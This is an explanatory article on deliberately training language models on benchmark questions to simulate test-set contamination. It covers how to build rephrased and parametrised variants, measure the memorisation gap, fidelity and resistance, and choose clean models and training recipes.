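# Training a Model on Benchmark Questions to Simulate Contamination and Measure the Memorisation Gap

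## What the method is and what it is meant to show

To simulate contamination, researchers deliberately train a language model on the questions of a published test, then compare its accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on altered versions. If the model does far better on the published questions, they usually conclude that it has memorised answers without learning how to reach them. The experiment matters because public tests leak into the data companies use to train their models, and outsiders can seldom check whether a particular test has leaked.

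### Benchmarks and leaks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that evaluators use to compare models. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, MATH has 5,000 test problems from mathematics competitions, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks based on real faults in open-source software.

A model's score on those 5,000 competition problems is useful mainly as an estimate of how well it would do on other problems of the same kind. If the model has seen none of the problems before, a score of 70% is evidence that it would solve about 70% of similar ones. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, makes that inference unreliable, because the model may have memorised some of the answers, which wouldn't help it solve new problems. OpenAI's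 *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to giving students the exam and its solutions beforehand.

Most leaks can happen without bad intent, because developers gather training text from the web, which also contains the benchmarks and many discussions of their solutions. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) lists less visible routes, such as paraphrases of test questions and synthetic training data from an older model that was itself contaminated. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public code repositories that many developers use for training. OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that each could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks. Gemini 3 Flash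 did so when given only a task's ID. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

Developers try to filter test questions out of training data, with mixed success. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish that data. One of the training sets contained at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark word for word, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. The researchers also found items equivalent in content, but not in wording, to every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. Standard filters look mainly for matching text, and no single filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents. For most released models, nobody outside the company can run such a search, so evaluators look for signs of a leak in the model's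 answers.

### Training, recalling and solving

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which number in the billions in current models. In pretraining, the model starts with random weights and adjusts them as it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous general collection. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as questions with worked solutions. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the existing weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Where a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, LoRA learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, and the layer then uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 has only 65,536 to train.

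A model recalls an answer when the question brings back something it stored during training. It solves a problem when it works through steps that would still give the right answer if the details changed. A correct answer looks the same either way, and models often combine recall with solving. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the hidden tests require a parameter named "edit_only", which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 drew on knowledge of the release that introduced the parameter. The model still had to write working code, but it had information that someone new to the problem would have lacked.

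### The four steps

In its basic form the experiment runs as follows.

1. Take a clean model, meaning one that the experimenter believes has not seen the benchmark.
2. Train a copy of it on the originals, which are the questions exactly as they stand in the published benchmark, together with their answers. Continue until the copy stops improving. The result is the contaminated copy.
3. Score the contaminated copy on the originals and on variants, which are changed versions meant to test the same skill at the same difficulty. Score the clean model on both sets too.
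4. Compare. For each model, accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on their variants is the memorisation gap.

The clean model's scores matter because the variants may be harder than the originals by accident. In that case, even a model that has memorised nothing will show a gap, and only the growth in the gap during training can be attributed to the training.

An invented question shows how variants separate recall from calculation.

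| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 95 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 73 |
| Rephrased variant | A bakery had 14 trays of rolls, 12 to a tray. Customers bought 95 of them. How many remain? | 73 |
| Parametrised variant | A baker fills 17 trays with 11 rolls each and sells 120 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 67 |

A rephrased variant has new wording and the same answer. A parametrised variant, also called a functional variation, comes from a program that swaps names or numbers in the original. A model that multiplies and subtracts will get all three questions right. A model that associates "73" only with the exact wording of the original will probably miss both variants. A model that associates "73" with the baker story, however it is worded, will pass the rephrased variant and fail the parametrised one. A model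 can therefore have memorised a good deal and still show only a small gap on rephrased variants.

### What researchers use the result for

Some researchers want to show that a set of variants resists memorisation, meaning that a model cannot raise its score on the variants just by memorising the originals. A benchmark's designers need to know this if they hope to offer the variants as a substitute once the originals have leaked. Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment for this purpose in *Putnam-AXIOM*, using university competition problems. The experiment suits the purpose well because the claim is about the variants and the experimenter controls the leak. The result therefore tests the claim directly, at least for the model and training used.

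Researchers also use the method to calibrate contamination detectors, which estimate from a model's behaviour whether a benchmark has leaked into its training. To measure how often a detector is wrong, they need models whose training history is known, such as deliberately contaminated copies. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, tested their detector on such copies before applying it to released models. *DVD* (2026) does the same with models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. It leaves out closed models because it is impractical for outsiders to train them.

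Researchers also use these pairs of models to test remedies meant to suppress memorised answers while the model is running. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) describes the set-up as common practice. In this set-up, one copy trains on general instructions mixed with benchmark questions, each repeated one, three or five times, and a clean counterpart trains on the same number of examples but no benchmark questions. A good remedy should make the first copy behave like the second. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, point out that comparing average scores can hide a remedy's failure to do this. Suppose a remedy leaves the chance of a right answer 20 points too high on half of the questions and pushes it 20 points too low on the rest. The average then matches the clean model's, even though the chance of a right answer differs from the clean model's on every question.

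The most ambitious use is to support a claim about a released model whose training data are unknown. The argument runs that the contaminated copy has a large gap, the released model has a large gap too, and so the released model must have trained on the test. This needs premises that the experiment does not supply. Training on the originals showed that a leak can produce a gap. The claim about the released model requires that little else does. In terms of odds:

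odds of a leak after seeing the gap = odds before × P(gap | leak) ÷ P(gap | no leak)

Simulated contamination helps to estimate P(gap | leak), the probability of seeing a gap this large if the benchmark leaked. Suppose this is 80%, and a leak seemed as likely as not beforehand. If only 5% of models without a leak would show a gap this large, the odds of a leak rise to 16 to 1. If 60% of them would, perhaps because the variants are harder than they look, the odds are only 4 to 3, and the gap is almost no evidence of a leak. Testing the contaminated copy cannot show whether 5% or 60% is right. Even the 80% holds only if the real leak resembled the simulated one in timing and in dose, meaning how many times the model saw each original question relative to its other training data.

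### Two definitions of contamination

Researchers use "contamination" for two different things, and *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no unified definition. The older usage defines contamination by its cause, so a model is contaminated if test questions were in its training data. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines it more carefully as any leaked information that points to the correct answer of at least one test question. This includes reworded questions with their answers, but generally excludes test questions without answers and practice on other questions of the same type.

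Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination by its effect. They call a model contaminated if its benchmark score is inflated relative to other models and the advantage does not carry over to similar questions, regardless of how the inflation came about. They argue that training sets are now so large that almost every model has been trained on some test questions, so a definition based on such exposure no longer separates trustworthy scores from untrustworthy ones. The drawback of their definition is that whether a model counts as contaminated depends on which similar questions the evaluator picks.

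A model can count as contaminated under the definition by cause but not under the definition by effect. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted benchmark questions into the pretraining data of a small model, some of them 144 times, and then continued training it on fresh text. After enough of this training, the model did no better on the inserted questions than on questions it had never seen, so the leak no longer inflated its score. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found significant forgetting.

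Selection can also produce a memorisation gap without contamination. Suppose a laboratory trains 200 models on data free of test questions, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and releases whichever scores highest on a benchmark of 500 questions. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 200 will typically score about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, or about 56%. It will score only about 50% on fresh variants, so its benchmark score is inflated and it has a memorisation gap of about 6 points, even though it never saw a test question. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes a slower form of this selection, in which a field overfits to a popular benchmark by keeping the techniques that happen to do well on it.

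The memorisation gap measures an effect that leaked test questions can cause. Anyone who infers a leak from the gap needs a reason to think that the two coincide in the case at hand.

### Where the method comes from

The idea of leaking test data on purpose and measuring the consequences goes back to Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*. They pretrained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia text mixed with half of the labelled examples from a sentiment test, in which the task is to grade a sentence from very negative to very positive. They then fine-tuned the model for the task. "Memorisation" was how much better the pretrained model filled in missing labels for test examples it had seen than for those it had not. "Exploitation" was how much better the fine-tuned model did the task itself on the seen examples than on the unseen ones. With 200 copies of the test data in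 the mixture, memorisation reached 60% and exploitation almost 40%. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorisation was still 15% but exploitation was below 1%, so the model had stored some labels but made almost no use of them.

The variants came not from Magar and Schwartz but from Srivastava and colleagues, who rewrote 2,060 of the MATH problems as small programs. For each problem, one function draws new values, another writes the question and a third computes the answer, so each run produces a new test. They scored the leading systems of the time without training any models. GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the 5,000 original problems, but only 541 in both the original form and all three new versions. Srivastava and colleagues called this 58% relative fall a "reasoning gap", and found gaps of up to 80% for other models.

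Srivastava and colleagues use a rule so strict that a model with an independent 80% chance of solving each version of each problem would show a gap of 49% (1 − 0.8³) even if it had memorised nothing. But strictness cannot be the main explanation for the gap they measured, which was already close to its final size with a single fresh version. A more serious weakness is that they had no model with a known leak to compare against, so they had to assume that the gap came from memorisation.

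Gulati and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2025 by training a model on original problems and testing it on functional variations. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) then leaked the test set during pretraining, as Magar and Schwartz had. They trained small models, with 34 to 344 million weights, from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. At around 100 copies, accuracy on the original problems jumped to near its maximum. Accuracy on rephrased problems, and on problems with new numbers, stayed at the level of models that had seen no copies, which was practically zero. Models this small cannot solve competition mathematics, so they could only get answers right from memory. A larger model with some mathematical skill might well recognise a memorised problem in new wording, or learn something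 from the solutions that helps when the numbers change.

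## Choosing and checking the variants

A variant can expose only the kind of memory that it disrupts. A model may have stored the question's text word for word. It may have stored the answer and linked it to the question's content, whatever the wording. Or it may have stored the steps or formula that lead to the answer.

### Kinds of change

The table lists the variants from the smallest change to the largest. The last three columns show whether each kind of memory still helps a model answer the variant.

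| Change | New answer? | Exact string | Answer | Solution method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and synonyms | No | Little help | Helps | Helps |
| Full rephrasing | No | No help | Helps | Helps |
| Translation | No | No help | Helps, at least if it is a number | Helps |
| Renamed variables | No | Little help | Helps | Helps |
| New constants | Nearly always | No help | No help | Helps |
| Altered problem structure | Usually | No help | No help | Helps in part |
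| New question on the same topic | Yes | No help | No help | Only general technique helps |

Small edits are enough to disrupt recall of an exact string. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected competition problems that a model could complete word for word from part of the text. A detector that looks for such completions therefore catches all of the original problems. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, it caught only 15.8% after light edits to the wording, 16.7% after full rephrasing and 12.2% after translation into French. Rephrasing and translation were thus hardly more effective than light edits at disrupting this kind of recall.

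A model that can no longer complete the text may still connect the content with the answer, as with the baker's 73 rolls. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a GSM8K variant in which Janet's ducks "produce" 16 eggs a day instead of laying them. The variant keeps the numbers in the same order and still includes the ducks, the muffins and the farmers' market.

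In a multiple-choice test, a model may memorise the text of the right option, and rewording only the question leaves that text intact. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured the effect on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 100 of the questions, each followed by the text of its correct option. Relative to 100 questions left out of the training, accuracy rose by 49 points on the originals and 51 points on variants with a reworded question and the old options, so there was no gap between the two despite a very large leak. When they reworded the options as well, the model still gained about 20 points on average over four training runs, although none of the reworded options had appeared in its training data.

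### The growing spiral

Putnam-AXIOM, the set of university competition problems from Gulati and colleagues, contains a good example of a variant with new constants. The original problem, from the 2011 competition, is about growing spirals. A growing spiral starts at (0, 0) and has at least two straight segments, each longer than the one before, which go east, then north, west, south, east again and so on. The task is to count the points with whole-number coordinates between 0 and 2011 at which no growing spiral can end. The variant replaces 2011 with 4680, renames the variables x, y and P as w, v and L, and rewords the question.

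With N for the largest coordinate, the official solution shows that the following points are out of reach:

- (0, y) for y from 0 to N, which makes N + 1 points
- (x, 0) for x from 1 to N, which makes N points
- (x, 1) for x from 1 to N, which makes another N points
- (x, 2) for x from 2 to N, which makes N − 1 points
- (x, 3) for x from 3 to N, which makes N − 2 points

The total is 5N − 2. For N = 2011 this gives 10053, and for N = 4680 it gives 23398.

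A correct answer to the variant rules out bare recall of the original answer, 10053, but not recall of the published solution. A model that memorised the derivation only has to replace 2011 with 4680 to get the variant right. It doesn't need to be able to work out which points are unreachable, which is the hard part of the problem.

Testing for that requires changing the problem's structure. For example, a variant could allow a segment to be as long as the one before it, instead of strictly longer. A spiral could then go one step east and one step north and end at (1, 1), which the original rule forbids. The formula 5N − 2 would give too high a number, and the model would have to redo the analysis. But somebody must solve the new problem correctly, and it may be easier or harder than the old one.

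Gulati and colleagues made variations of 100 problems but changed constants in only 37 of them. In the other 63, they renamed variables and reworded the text, and the answer stayed the same. A model that had memorised all 100 original answers and recognised every variation, but couldn't solve any of the problems, would score 100% on the originals and 63% on the variations. Its memorisation gap would be 37 points, even though its whole score came from memory. An evaluator who uses a mixed set like this should report the two groups separately.

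The opposite mistake is to treat ordinary solving as recall. He et al. describe a model that correctly answers 72 degrees when asked for the smallest rotation that maps a regular pentagon onto itself. It answers 60 for a hexagon, 72 again for the bare keywords "minimum rotation degrees, regular pentagon, symmetry", and 80 for an impossible polygon with 4.5 sides. Dividing 360 by the number of sides produces all four answers, while a memorised "72" could not produce 60 or 80. He et al. take the full solution from keywords alone as a sign of direct recall, but the keywords contain everything the calculation needs. They also call the hexagon question a rephrasing, though it has a new constant and a new answer. The 4.5-sided case does show the model applying a formula without noticing that the question makes no sense, but a model could have that weakness without ever having seen the pentagon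 question.

### Fidelity and resistance

Writing new questions from scratch avoids most of these difficulties, but it is expensive. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* that GPQA, a set of 448 science questions written by experts, cost more than $120,000, or about $270 a question. Evaluators therefore prefer to update existing benchmarks automatically. Sun and colleagues compared 20 strategies for doing so.

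Sixteen of the strategies keep the question's meaning, for example by adding typos, swapping in synonyms, translating, shuffling the answer options or combining several such changes. The other four use a strong language model such as GPT-4 to write new questions from the old ones. The study covered ten models with 3 to 34 billion weights and five benchmarks: GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), TruthfulQA (whether models give truthful answers) and RepliQA (questions about fictional people and places). For each pair of model and benchmark, Sun and colleagues made contaminated copies of the model with a mild recipe and an intensive one.

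They compared results question by question, not by average score. Let R(model, questions) be the list of results, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let H be the share of questions on which two such lists differ. Then:

fidelity = 1 − H(R(clean model, originals), R(clean model, variants))

resistance = 1 − H(R(clean model, variants), R(contaminated copy, variants))

Fidelity is high when a clean model gets the same questions right and wrong in their original and variant forms. Resistance is high when training on the originals leaves the results on the variants unchanged. Suppose a clean model scores 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 on five original questions and 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 on their variants. The scores differ on one question in five, so fidelity is 0.8. If the contaminated copy scores 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 on the variants, it differs from the clean model on two of the five, so resistance is 0.6.

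Fidelity also limits the baseline gap, which is the gap a clean model shows before any training on the originals. Accuracy on the originals and the variants cannot differ by more than the share of questions with different results, so the baseline gap is at most 1 − fidelity. At a fidelity of 0.985, the gap is at most 1.5 points in either direction. At 0.666, it could reach about 33 points, although it may be small if the differences cancel out.

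Sun and colleagues found no strategy that reliably scored high on both measures, as an ideal one would. The figures below are averages over the ten models after mild training.

| Strategy | Benchmark | Fidelity | Resistance | Resistance with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation (into Chinese and back) | GSM8K | 0.985 | 0.747 | 0.748 |
| Translation into Chinese | GSM8K | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.748 |
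| Translation into Chinese | RepliQA | 0.962 | 0.966 | 0.709 |
| MPA (six changes combined) | MMLU | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.882 |
| Analysis Extension (a new question about how concepts relate) | MMLU | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.882 |

Back-translation gave no protection on GSM8K. Its very high fidelity suggests that many questions came back from Chinese almost word for word. Even replacing words with synonyms lowered fidelity more, to 0.864. At the other extreme, training on the original MMLU questions changed only 3% of results on the Analysis Extension questions, but clean models' results on a third of those questions differed from their results on the originals. One original ARC-Challenge question asks for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide. The new version asks how those products compare with the products of other neutralisation reactions. It is harder, and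 its answer comes from the language model that wrote it.

None of the sixteen strategies that keep the meaning had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged questions on all five benchmarks. The four strategies that write new questions had higher resistance than the originals on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried them, but they reduced fidelity.

Translation into Chinese on RepliQA looks like an exception, with fidelity and resistance both above 0.96, but the fidelity is misleading. One of the models gained 92.9 points on RepliQA from intensive training, so it can have answered at most 7.1% of the questions correctly beforehand. A clean model that fails nearly every question in English will also fail nearly every question in Chinese, which counts as high fidelity. The resistance is more informative, because the contaminated copies had learned many of the fictional facts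 in English, yet their results in Chinese hardly changed. Translation may have done nothing on GSM8K because the answers are numbers, which look the same in both languages.

Resistance also reflects more than memorisation. On the unchanged GSM8K questions, a resistance of 0.748 means that mild training changed the result on 25.2% of them. Average accuracy rose by about 11.5 points, which implies that about 18% of the questions went from wrong to right and about 7% went from right to wrong. Memorising the answers cannot explain that 7%. Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour generally, and questions near the edge of its ability can flip in either direction. Even without any training between runs, a model with an independent 80% chance of solving each question each time would get the same result on only 68% of the questions (0.8² + 0.2²). Fidelity falls for the same reason, even when the variants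 are exactly as hard as the originals.

General learning also lowers resistance. If training on 1,319 arithmetic problems teaches a model to set out its working more carefully, the model will do better on every set of variants, including a perfect one. A low resistance figure therefore shows that the trained copy differs from the clean model, but not whether memorisation caused the difference. To decide that, an evaluator needs other evidence, such as results on questions the copy never saw.

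### Leaks that consist of variants

So far the model has trained on the original questions. A real leak may instead contain reworded versions, in which case the model won't have seen the original wording but may still do well on the originals.

Yang and colleagues showed this in 2023 with Meta's Llama 2, which newer models have since overtaken. They had a language model rewrite each test question until a standard filter no longer detected it, trained Llama 2 on the rewritten questions, and tested it on the originals. The version with 7 billion weights rose from 14.6% to 86.7% on GSM8K and from 45.3% to 82.0% on MMLU. Training on a Chinese translation of the MMLU questions and options still raised its MMLU score to 74.3%. A related coding model of the same size rose from 32.9% to 67.7% on HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, after training on rewritten Python solutions, and to 45.7%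 after training on solutions in C. Because the training covered whole test sets, general practice may explain part of these gains, but it can hardly explain all 72 points on GSM8K.

Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens by accident and what effect a realistic amount of it has. They use "soft contamination" to mean training on semantic duplicates, which are items where learning to solve the item is enough to solve the test question, however different the wording. A more general problem with the same algorithm counts as a duplicate. They found at least one duplicate in Olmo 3's training data for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming contest tasks. The true share is probably higher, because they searched only 1% of the pretraining data.

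They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the original questions from both halves. On MBPP, the model started at 46.4%. Training on exact copies raised its accuracy to 63.0% on the copied half but only 48.8% on the other half, a clear sign that it had memorised answers. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy to 55.1% and 53.6% respectively, so most of the gain extended to questions without a duplicate. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, both exact copies and semantic duplicates raised accuracy from 66% to between 85% and 88% on both halves. Training on texts that resembled the questions but were not duplicates made little difference on either benchmark.

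Reworded logic puzzles from ZebraLogic hardly helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Olmo 3 was also a poor clean model for MBPP and ZebraLogic because its training data already contained leaks. The MuSR results are the most reliable because Spiesberger and colleagues found no MuSR duplicates in the data they searched.

To simulate a realistic level of contamination, one study used the rate it had estimated from MBPP, about four duplicates of a given question per 10,000 training examples. It fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for ten passes over data with this share of MuSR duplicates, and compared them with copies trained without duplicates. The models trained on duplicates scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean copies on questions that had duplicates in the training data, and 10 to 11 points higher on questions that did not.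 For Olmo 3, part of the difference on questions without duplicates arose because the clean copy got worse during training.

Whether a released model has trained on such material depends heavily on its developer's filter. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a filter that looks for runs of eight matching tokens (words or parts of words) and states that it will not find paraphrased or translated questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) treats paraphrases and translations as contamination. Its filter uses a similarity search to find suspicious training examples, and a language model then judges each one. To test this filter, the developers made over 10,000 variants of questions from two benchmarks, using 13 kinds of change. The filter removed 20,671 fine-tuning examples, only about 0.09% of the total, but these matched 1,808 questions from 22 of the 30 benchmarks checked.

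Rephrased variants may show no gap after a leak because the leak can also raise accuracy on the variants. If it raises accuracy by *a* points on the originals and *b* points on the variants, the gap grows by *a* − *b*.

Opoku and Banahene measured both parts on GSM8K. They trained four models of 1 to 1.7 billion weights on the original wording of 100 questions, four times each, and used another 100 questions for comparison. The leaked questions gained 25 points in the original wording and 19 points in rephrasings that the models had never seen, so comparing the two would show only 6 points. Opoku and Banahene estimate that 76% of the gain carried over to the rephrasings, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%, so the data don't rule out that all of it did. One of the models, StableLM-2-1.6B, gained 18 points on the originals and 21 on the rephrasings, so the gap between them shrank even though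 the model had learned nearly a fifth of the leaked questions.

If the leak consists of paraphrases, the gap between scores on the originals and the paraphrases can turn negative. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) reanalysed results from models that Dekoninck and colleagues had deliberately contaminated. Training on the original test questions raised the gap by 18.7 points on average. Training on the paraphrases lowered it by 9.1 points, and none of the eight models trained this way was flagged as contaminated. Xiao and Cheng detected this leak by comparing scores on the paraphrases with scores on newly generated questions, which differed by 33.4 points.

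To allow for reworded leaks, an evaluator therefore needs variants with new answers as well as rephrased ones. Even variants with new answers can miss the effect of training on many semantic duplicates, because the model may have learned a method that works across the benchmark. It will then do well on new constants and perhaps on new questions of the same type. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation when the improvement does not extend to related benchmarks. It can make a score overstate broader ability without producing a memorisation gap.

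### Checking a set of variants

A faulty variant widens the gap just as a memorised original does, because the model is marked right on the original and wrong on the variant. If a share *e* of the variants have a wrong answer in the key, and the model would solve a share *s* of them with a correct key, the errors add about *s* × *e* to the gap. Faulty variants therefore make stronger models look more contaminated. With 5% errors, a model that solves 40% of the questions shows a false gap of 2 points, and a model that solves 95% shows almost 5.

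Sun and colleagues give an example from TruthfulQA. The original question is "At what age can you vote?" The MPA strategy added several sentences of context that limited the question to the United States, so the original answer was no longer correct.

For rephrased variants, a script can catch many such errors. Opoku and Banahene used one to check that every GSM8K variant kept the numbers and answer of its original and was a reasonable length. For ARC-Challenge, the script also checked that the options were intact and that the new wording differed enough from the old. Twelve rewrites were too similar, and the researchers replaced them before testing any model. A model can answer a near-copy by recalling the exact string of the original, which hides part of the gap. Such a script might still miss an added condition like the one in the voting question, since all the original numbers can remain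 in place.

A program that makes parametrised variants should first reproduce the original answer, returning 10053 when given 2011. Testing the formula on a small grid also helps, because a computer can search there for spirals that end at each point. The program also needs limits on the values it draws. For example, a baker with 17 trays of 11 rolls has 187 rolls and cannot sell 190. A solution may also depend on a special property of the original constant. If it relies on 2011 being prime, for instance, it would fail for 4680. Gulati and colleagues left out problems whose solutions do not generalise to other constants.

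They describe the resulting variations as equally difficult, but problems that are equally hard for a mathematician may not be equally hard for a language model. Scoring a clean model on both the original problems and the variations tests this directly. On HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible ending for a short passage, Xiao and Cheng found that clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrased version, because paraphrasing had made the endings harder for every model. Without a correction for this baseline gap, the clean models would have looked as contaminated as those that had trained on the test.

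This check is informative only if the clean model has a moderate score. A model that fails every question will show no baseline gap, however much harder the variants are, and one that solves everything is nearly as uninformative. The result may also depend on the scoring method. In one of Opoku and Banahene's tests, two models that answered by writing the letter of their chosen option scored 8.8 points higher on the first version of a question than on its rewrites, although they could not have memorised the questions, which had never been public. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities that the models gave to each option, neither model did clearly better on the first version.

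Those unpublished questions came from what Opoku and Banahene call a control bank, which is useful when no clean model is available. The evaluator writes new questions in the style of the benchmark, makes variants of them by the same procedure used for the benchmark questions, and scores the suspect model on both versions. Since the model cannot have seen either version, any gap must come from the rewriting or from chance. The bank has to be large. Opoku and Banahene's 60 arithmetic and 40 science questions left margins of error of 5 to 12 points, and they recommend at least as many control questions as benchmark questions. The method also assumes that rewriting affects control and benchmark questions in the same way, which is less certain if a language model wrote the control questions and people wrote the benchmark.

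Finally, people should read a random sample of the variants. They should do so before any scoring, so that the results cannot influence which variants the evaluator discards. Human readers are needed because language models now write many of the variants, and a checker from the same model family may miss the writing model's errors. Opoku and Banahene only partly followed this procedure, since they finished reading after they had the results and concentrated on the variants most likely to be faulty. They found one ungrammatical question and no wrong answers.

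If reviewers read *n* randomly chosen variants and find no fault, they can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/*n*. After 100 variants without a fault, the rate could still be as high as 3%, enough to give a nearly perfect model a false gap of 3 points. Reviewers would have to read 300 without finding a fault to lower that limit to 1 point.

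## Training the model on the original questions

Once the variants are ready, the experimenter can make the contaminated copy. Training on the test set can produce very different memorisation gaps, depending on the starting model, the training text, the number of repetitions and when training stops.

### Choosing a clean model

If the starting model has already memorised some of the original questions, its baseline gap will include that memorisation, and the gap added by training will be too small. The safest precaution is to use a benchmark published after the developer collected the model's training data. Fictional content such as RepliQA's also helps, because a model can't have learned it from another source.

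Another good option is a model with public training data, which the experimenter can search for the test questions, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo 3. The search can also find similar questions that the model was trained on. For example, the training data of the earlier OLMo 2 include GSM8K's official practice questions, as Ye, Kim and colleagues note in *LUMOS* (2026). Such a model may have learned the style of the test questions without having been trained on them.

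For most other models, the experimenter has to rely on detectors. Sun and colleagues screened 14 candidates with three of them:

- Min-K% Prob averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a question. A high average suggests that the model has seen the text before.
- The Sharded Rank Comparison Test measures whether the model gives the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled order.
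- TS-Guessing hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and has the model fill it in. A close match suggests that the model has seen the question.

The researchers kept a model only if it passed every applicable test on ARC-Challenge, MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. This ruled out Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma-7B and OLMo-7B. Qwen2.5-3B clearly failed, since its guesses at hidden ARC-Challenge options had an overlap score of 0.67, against a cut-off of 0.4, and no accepted model scored above 0.27. OLMo-7B may have been unlucky. It failed the order test on TruthfulQA with a p-value of 0.044, but 14 models and four benchmarks give 56 p-values, and about three would fall below 0.05 even if every model were uncontaminated. Its only other failure was a Min-K% score exactly equal to the threshold.

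Passing the tests is not strong evidence that a model is clean, either. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B passed although a smaller model from the same family failed, and models from one family usually share much of their training data. All ten accepted models also count as clean on GSM8K, but only two of the detectors work on that benchmark because its questions have no answer options to hide. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes GSM8K as widely acknowledged to have leaked into pretraining data.

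The experimenter must also choose between a base model, which has only been pretrained, and one already tuned to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned model already answers in a form that a grader can read, so less of its later improvement will come from learning the format. However, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) warns that the earlier tuning has effects that are hard to separate from those of the new training.

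### Answers, solutions and the loss

The training examples can contain either final answers alone or full worked solutions. Training on answers alone comes closest to pure memorisation, because it doesn't show the model how to reach them. Solutions better match tests in which the model writes out its reasoning, and leaks from web pages that discuss the problems. But they also teach methods, which can raise accuracy on the variants. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on its own correct reasoning improved its accuracy on new problems of the same kind. For the many benchmarks that publish only answers, the experimenter has to generate the solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, obtained them from a more advanced reasoning model.

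Another choice is which tokens count towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token that actually comes next. Tao and colleagues write out the two usual forms:

pretraining loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens), summed over the whole text

fine-tuning loss = −Σ log p(answer token | question and earlier answer tokens), summed over the answer only

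Computing the loss on both the question and the answer is closer to a leak in pretraining, but the model then also learns to reproduce the question. If the loss covers only the answer, all of the training goes towards what the evaluator will grade. The difference is large for multiple-choice tests. If the question and options take up 99 tokens and the answer is a single letter, the letter makes up 1% of the tokens in the pretraining loss, so the average loss could fall a long way while the model learned hardly any answers.

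The examples should also follow the grader's format. For GSM8K, Sun and colleagues' grader reads the number after a "####" marker and allows the model at most 256 tokens. A copy that learns to omit the marker or exceed the limit will lose points even when its arithmetic is right.

### Weights, repetitions and other data

LoRA needs little enough compute to repeat for many models and settings. Full fine-tuning is closer to what a developer with ample compute would do, and it doesn't limit how much the model can change. LoRA results may therefore not hold for full fine-tuning, so an experimenter with enough compute should run both on at least one model.

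Sun and colleagues trained all the weights, using two recipes. In the mild recipe, they mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction-following dataset, and trained for one pass to imitate an accidental leak. In the intensive recipe, they trained on the benchmark alone for three passes to imitate a developer who cheats. Both recipes therefore showed the model each question three times. Even in the mild recipe, GSM8K questions made up about 17% of the training examples.

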